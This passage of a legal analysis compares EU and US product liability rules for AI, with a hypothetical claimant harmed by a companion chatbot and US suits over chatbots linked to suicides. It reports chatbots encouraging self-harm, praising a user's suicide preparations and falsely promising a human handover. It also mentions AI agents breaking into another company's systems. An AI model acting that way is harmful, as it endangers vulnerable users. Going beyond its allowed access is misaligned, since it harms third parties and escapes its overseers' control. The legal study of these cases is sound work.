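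The 2028 date matters more for product liability than the 2027 one. Flawed recruitment and credit systems mostly cause discrimination or financial loss, which the 2024 Directive does not compensate. A flawed medical device can injure someone, but a claimant can already rely on the EU's separate medical device rules.

The postponement changes little for C, because a companion chatbot is not normally a high-risk system. The Act's bans on certain practices, in force since February 2025, are more promising. They cover AI that distorts people's behaviour through manipulative techniques, or by exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability, in a way that causes significant harm. But C would have to show that the chatbot did this, which is hard if it mostly agreed with whatever C wrote. P could also argue that a ban on a practice is not a "product safety requirement".

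The proposed EU KIDS Act may add a more specific rule. According to Renew Europe, it would require providers to keep children away from chatbot features that imitate personal relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependency. If it becomes law, a child's family could cite a breach, but an adult like C could not. The family would still have to persuade the court that lawmakers meant the rule to prevent self-harm as well as dependency.

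### Software, services and information

C's claim also assumes that the chatbot is a product. The 2024 Directive does not cover services as such, and a chatbot that runs on P's servers could look like one. The European Law Institute proposes, tentatively, to ask who is using the software. A person who buys a defective car uses a product, while a taxi passenger receives a service from the company that uses the car. The Institute suggests four criteria:

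- who chooses this software over other ways of doing the job;
- who decides when and how often to run it;
- who enters the prompts or other data;
- who is first to check the output.

All four point to C, who picked the chatbot, opened it at will, typed the messages and read the answers. They would point to a human therapist if C had consulted one who used AI to draft replies. The therapist would then be providing a service, and C would have to bring a claim under national law or against the maker of the drafting tool.

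A service provider that built its own tool may still be liable as a manufacturer. In *Veedfald* (2001), a Danish hospital used a defective fluid for a transplant that another hospital under the same owner had made. The CJEU held that product liability applied even though nobody had sold the fluid. By analogy, a social media company that develops its own content-moderation software could be liable if that software fills a depressed user's feed with negative posts. The Institute warns that the CJEU may refuse to extend *Veedfald* to software so closely tied to a service. A provider that only uses someone else's defective product does not become its manufacturer.

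P might instead argue that its chatbot only supplied information, which recital 13 excludes. In *Krone* (2021), the CJEU refused to apply product liability to a newspaper that had printed harmful health advice. The Institute would limit that exclusion to content that an AI system merely displays. A dangerous typing error in a user's home remedy is information if a platform only shows it, but if an AI system writes the remedy, or has learned to pick the most dangerous of several versions, the harm comes from how the software works. On that view P's argument fails, because its chatbot wrote the words C read. The distinction is sensible, since a chatbot does little except produce answers, but the CJEU has not yet adopted it.

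### Losses that the Directive does not cover

Even when a claimant proves a defect, Article 6 allows compensation only for death and personal injury, damage to property other than the defective product itself, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for work even in part. The Directive covers only damage suffered by natural persons, so a company has no claim of its own under it if an AI agent wrecks the company's systems.

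Psychological harm counts only if it is "medically recognised". Under recital 21, it must affect the victim's general state of health and be such that it could require treatment. If the chatbot had frightened and manipulated C for six months without causing a diagnosable illness, C would get nothing under the Directive.

Under Recital 24 of the Product Liability Directive, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves give rise to liability. The Directive therefore does not compensate someone who loses their savings through an investment app, or whom a recruitment system rejects because of their sex. A user whose conversations were leaked would have to rely on data protection law, because the Directive covers the destruction of data but not its disclosure.

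These victims can still sue under other laws, but they usually cannot rely on Articles 9 and 10. In most negligence claims, they must prove fault under national rules that differ between Member States.

### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help with those fault-based claims. According to the European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022), the proposal covered claims by individuals or companies against developers, providers and users of AI, for any damage that national law compensates.

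The proposal would have helped claimants in two main ways. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, if a defendant refused, would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. They would also have presumed that the defendant's fault caused what the AI system did, if the claimant proved the fault and the link was reasonably likely. For example, an employer might ignore the instructions for monitoring a recruitment system, which then rejects a qualified woman. She would have to prove the employer's breach, but the court could presume that it led to the rejection. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025) also gave discrimination in recruitment as an example of a claim the proposal would have simplified.

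The directive would have done much less for C. Its disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems, and it presumed a causal link only between the defendant's fault and the AI's output, so C would still have had to prove that the output led to the injury. Cristina Frattone, in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), criticises another limit in Recital 15 of the proposal, which appeared to exclude damage "caused by a human assessment" where the AI had only given advice. Frattone thinks courts could have narrowed that exclusion to cases in which the advice had not substantially shaped the decision, but the text did not say so.

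### The withdrawal

The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive. The annex to its work programme, *Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025* (2025), gives the reason as "No foreseeable agreement" and says the Commission will assess whether to make another proposal or take a different approach. The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July. Its *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025), which lists the directive, was published in the Official Journal on 6 October.

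Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, justified the withdrawal by arguing that the directive would have produced fragmented national rules, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Frattone notes that the announcement followed criticism of EU regulation by US Vice President JD Vance, but adds that the proposal was already in trouble. Parliament was also divided over the proposal. Its internal market committee called it premature and unnecessary in May 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. That December, the legal affairs committee declined to challenge the withdrawal in court.

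### The dispute in October 2026

MEPs took up the argument again in a plenary debate on 22 October 2026. Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed the withdrawal on "a big reluctance by the Council", which represents national governments, and said that the AI Act and the 2024 Directive already covered some aspects of liability, according to Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. The centre-right is not united, however, as Axel Voss, another of its members, had earlier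 joined the Socialist Brando Benifei in asking the Commission to revive the directive, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*.

| Gap in the 2024 Directive | What the AI Act offers | What the 2022 proposal would have added |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, for example in recruitment | High-risk duties from December 2027, with fines but no damages | Disclosure, and a presumed link between fault and output |
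| Pure economic loss, or distress short of illness | No damages | Easier proof, but only where national law compensates the loss |
| Losses suffered by companies | No damages | The same help, because companies could claim |
| Careless use of AI in a service | Some duties for users of high-risk systems | Easier proof, possibly not where the AI only advised a human |
| A human decision between output and injury | No rule on causation | Little, because the claimant still had to prove this step |

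The AI Act closes none of these gaps by itself. Benifei has pointed out that fines can punish a company without compensating its victims. Lawmakers have also postponed the Act's high-risk duties, which could at least help prove fault. The 2024 Directive gives opponents of new rules a better argument, because it already offers disclosure and presumptions for ordinary injuries caused by AI products, without requiring proof of fault. A second directive would add little in such cases.

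Van Sparrentak's phone charger is therefore a poor example, because the 2024 Directive already treats AI products much like chargers. She identifies a more serious gap when she calls for liability during testing and development. Stanciuc mentions that OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. The 2024 Directive would probably not cover such an incident if the model was neither on the market nor in service. Even if the Directive did apply, a company could not claim for its own losses.

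The two sides also disagree about fragmentation. The Green MEP Lagodinsky, in *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks*, argues that the withdrawal will cause it, while Virkkunen said the directive itself would. Both have a point, since the proposal would have harmonised some rules of proof but left each country to define fault, and without it those rules of proof differ too. Virkkunen's objection is an argument for a regulation, which would apply directly in every Member State. A European Parliament study from September 2024 recommended one covering all software. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems* describes a later study for Parliament that went further and called for strict liability for high-risk AI. Strict liability would remove the need to prove fault, but it would help C only if it also covered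 companion chatbots and settled when a person's own decision breaks the causal chain.

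## How the US consumer expectations test compares

American courts are already hearing claims much like C's. In many US states, a jury can find a product defective because it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, which sounds almost the same as the European standard. European lawmakers took much of their approach from the United States, but American lawyers have since narrowed their test, mainly because it gave jurors little help with complicated designs.

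### The ordinary consumer and the alternative design

Most American product liability law comes from state courts. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarizes that law in Restatements, which bind a state's courts only if those courts adopt them. Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965) makes a commercial seller liable, even without fault, for a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user. Comment i to that section defines "unreasonably dangerous" as more dangerous than an ordinary buyer with the community's common knowledge would expect. For example, butter is unreasonably dangerous if it is contaminated with poisonous fish oil, but not merely because it clogs arteries.

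The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998) makes consumer expectations one factor in a risk-benefit test for designs, because most people know what to expect of butter but few have a view on how the floor of a car should bend in a collision. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and omitting it makes the product not reasonably safe. The claimant therefore normally has to show what the manufacturer should have built instead. Section 3 relaxes this requirement for accidents of a kind that ordinarily happen only because of a defect.

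According to the European Law Institute, most US states adopted strict liability as section 402A describes it, and the newer Third Restatement has not yet gained widespread acceptance. Many states nevertheless weigh risks and benefits when they judge a design, so there is no single American test.

California, where lawyers have filed many of the leading chatbot and social media cases, uses both a consumer expectations test and a risk-benefit test. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a worker was hurt while operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground. The state's Supreme Court held that a design is defective if the product performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect in intended or reasonably foreseeable use. A design that passes this test is still defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. Once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer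 has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

*Soule v. General Motors* (1994) limited the consumer expectations test. In a collision, a wheel of Soule's Camaro broke loose and pushed the floor into her ankles. The California Supreme Court held that the jury should not have used the test, because ordinary experience does not show how a car's frame should behave in such a crash. Soule kept her award because the error had probably not affected the verdict. The court reserved the test for failures that breach consumers' "legitimate, commonly accepted minimum safety assumptions". Whether the test applies depends on how the product failed, not how complicated it is, so a car that explodes at a traffic light would qualify. Lawyers generally may not call experts to tell jurors what an ordinary consumer expects.

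### What Europe borrowed

The 1985 Directive "largely followed the model of US law", according to Wagner's *Liability Rules for the Digital Age* (2022). Like section 402A, it imposes liability without fault and defines a defect through expectations of safety. But the phrase "entitled to expect", which had already appeared in a 1977 Council of Europe convention, changed the test. Comment i to section 402A concerns what consumers contemplate, while the European wording allows a court to decide that they are entitled to expect more or less than that.

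Thirteen years after Europe adopted its version, the American Law Institute reduced consumer expectations from a separate test to one factor in judging whether a design is defective. A European judge who weighs risks against benefits is therefore taking an approach that American lawyers adopted earlier. Opponents of this approach can reply that EU lawmakers knew about the American alternative-design requirement in 2024 but left it out of Article 7. That point is fair but not decisive, because a court could consider an alternative design without requiring one.

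### The tests point by point

| | US expectations test | Third Restatement, design claims | 2024 Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | What an ordinary consumer expects | Whether a reasonable alternative design would have made the product safer | What the public is entitled to expect, or what the law requires |
| Who decides | Usually a jury | Usually a jury | A judge |
| Kinds of defect | Manufacturing, design and warnings | The same three | One definition |
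| Alternative design | Not required | Normally required | Not in the text, but courts may disagree |
| Obvious danger | Can defeat the claim | One factor | No separate rule |
| Injured bystanders | Covered in California and many other states | Covered | Covered |
| Software | Depends on the court | A product if its distribution and use are close enough to those of tangible goods | A product |

The word "entitled" makes the most difference where people expect little. If most users have learned that chatbots sometimes get drug doses wrong, a manufacturer can argue under comment i that such an error is no more dangerous than the ordinary consumer contemplates. A California claimant could then switch to the risk-benefit test, while a European judge could hold that the public is entitled to expect better. The EU standard can also help manufacturers. If drivers wrongly believe that a driver-assistance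 system needs no supervision, their belief supports an American claim, but a European judge may find it unreasonable unless the manufacturer's advertising encouraged it.

American jurors don't give reasons, so two juries can reach opposite verdicts on the same chatbot and leave no explanation for later juries. European judges have to explain their decisions, and higher courts can review their reasoning. Trial judges can also hear experts on what safeguards other developers use before deciding what the public may expect. Over time this should produce a body of reasoned rulings on particular kinds of AI behaviour, which American verdicts alone cannot produce.

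The three American defect categories could be hard to apply to AI. Suppose a developer's published rules forbid its chatbot to encourage self-harm, and the chatbot does so anyway. The claimant could call this a manufacturing defect, because the product departed from its intended design, and would then not have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. The developer would answer that every copy of the model is exactly as built, so any defect is in the design. EU lawmakers declined to adopt these categories, so a European claimant does not have to argue about which one applies.

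The US consumer expectations test is built around the buyer, which makes it hard to apply to bystanders. Section 402A leaves open whether it covers them, but California's Supreme Court extended protection to bystanders in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), partly because they have no chance to choose or inspect the product. The issue has already come up with chatbots. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man killing his mother and then himself (*OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, Daily Journal, 2026). Jurors considering the mother's death would have to rely on the expectations of ChatGPT's users, whether or not she was one of them. The European test avoids this problem because it is based on what the public at large is entitled to expect.

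None of this guarantees that European claimants will find it easier to win. Advocate's *Products liability in the European Union* (2025), by a UK-based lawyer, objects that claimants under the 1985 Directive usually still had to argue about fault in practice, because the issue tended to come up again when they tried to prove causation.

### What American courts have done with software

The best-known verdict on algorithmic design was not based on the consumer expectations test. A young woman identified as K.G.M. sued Meta and YouTube in Los Angeles Superior Court, alleging that they had designed their platforms to addict her as a minor. In October 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl had dismissed the product liability claims in the coordinated cases but let the negligence claim continue, as she recounts in *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike Third Party Misconduct* (2024). In her view, both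 of California's tests are designed for a static product with a clear function, whereas a platform adapts to each user, and users expect different things from it, as a grandmother who wants to see family photographs and a business looking for customers do.

The jury therefore had to judge the companies' conduct. On the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube, jurors had to decide whether the company "was negligent in the design or operation" of the platform, and whether a reasonable platform designer would have warned of the danger. The form had no question about consumer expectations or about risks and benefits. On 25 March the jurors found both companies liable, awarded $6 million and assigned Meta 70 percent of the responsibility, according to Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*. Judge Kuhl refused in June to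 overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

Calvert (2026), in *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling*, objects that the plaintiff's lawyers avoided free-speech protections by treating the platforms as defectively designed goods. That describes their strategy better than the verdict's legal basis, which was negligence. Because the verdict rested on negligence, it is weak evidence of what a court would decide under the European standard.

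Other judges have been more willing to treat software as a product. The federal court in the parallel social media litigation assessed features individually and allowed some to count as products, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which criticises Judge Kuhl's ruling. In *Neville v. Snap*, where families blamed Snapchat's design for their children's deaths from fentanyl bought through the app, a California judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the product claims proceed. Courts have also disagreed about whether the Uber app is a product. The American Law Institute is working on principles of civil liability for AI, and in June 2026 advisers discussed a draft that covers the line between products and services.

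In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to the company's chatbots, died by suicide. Her claims included strict liability for defective design and failure to warn. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app itself, but not where they concerned ideas or expressions within it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could apply either test. Conway's approach is narrower than the European Law Institute's proposal, which treats advice that an AI system writes itself as part of how the product works.

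In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Adam Raine's parents are suing in San Francisco Superior Court over his suicide. Their *First Amended Complaint* pleads both strict liability and negligence for ChatGPT's design and for its warnings. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they rely on the consumer expectations test, arguing that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI responded in November 2025 that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*).

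A California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026, according to the National Law Review. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers filed four more that October and expected them to join the same proceeding. The complaints show how claimants want to use the expectations test, but not whether jurors will agree.

*Benavides v. Tesla* produced a verdict on product liability. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction in Florida while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. It hit a parked car, killing one bystander, Naibel Benavides Leon, and badly injuring another, Dillon Angulo. Nobody doubted that a car is a product, and the claims that went to trial in federal court in Miami were for defective design and failure to warn. Florida's Supreme Court had kept the consumer expectations test in *Aubin v.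 Union Carbide* (2015) and refused to make claimants prove an alternative design. In August 2025 the jury put a third of the responsibility on Tesla, which left the company owing about $243 million, most of it punitive damages. It is unclear from the award whether jurors thought Autopilot drove worse than people expect or that Tesla had taught drivers to expect too much.

### Can ordinary people judge an AI system?

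Supporters of the expectations test say that people can judge what a product does without knowing how it works. SCOCAblog argues that a platform's design features are the same for every user, even if the content differs, and that no user expects normal use to cause addiction. The argument is stronger for some alleged chatbot failures, because jurors can decide whether they are acceptable without an engineer's help. In *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, for example, the family of a young man who died by suicide alleges that ChatGPT praised his preparations and displayed a message about handing him over to a human, but nobody took over (McGuireWoods, 2025).

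The opposing argument is that people have no settled expectations of systems this new and complex, so on many questions a juror's "expectation" would be little more than a guess. Most people would agree that a chatbot should not encourage suicide. Far fewer could say whether it should refuse to help with a novel in which a character dies by suicide, or how early it should end a conversation with someone who is distressed but finds it helpful to talk. If it ends such conversations too readily, it may abandon people who have nobody else to talk to at night.

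Each side is right about a different kind of failure, and *Soule* already distinguishes the two. A false promise of human help is close to the car exploding at a traffic light, which ordinary consumers can judge from their own expectations. Choosing the right moment to end a conversation is closer to the bending floor, which requires weighing risks and benefits. This may be why the Shamblin family pleads both tests. For the risk-benefit test, they list safer alternatives, such as ending conversations about self-harm and providing better crisis support. The court would need evidence of how those measures would disadvantage other users.

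The objection is much weaker in Europe, because a court there doesn't have to find that the public holds any particular expectation of chatbots. Judge Kuhl's premise that a product stays the same doesn't hold under the EU directive, which covers software and treats a product's ability to learn as a relevant circumstance. Users' differing purposes also matter less, because the court considers reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of the group the product is intended for.

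The difficulty of deciding how much safety to require also arises under the EU standard. A judge is no better placed than a juror to guess when a chatbot should end a conversation, and the EU's rules on disclosure and presumptions don't determine how much safety is enough. A Californian who loses under the consumer expectations test can still make the manufacturer justify its design under *Barker*, but a European claimant has only the expectations test unless the product breaches a safety law. Any weighing of risks and benefits therefore has to happen within that test.

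The CJEU could borrow the distinction in *Soule*, finding a defect in cases of plain failure without asking about alternative designs, and considering evidence of such designs in other cases. Article 7 does not require this, and some cases would be hard to classify. If a chatbot responds well to a suicidal user for three weeks but its safeguards fail during a very long overnight conversation, the claimant will call it a plain failure and the developer will call it a technical problem with long conversations.
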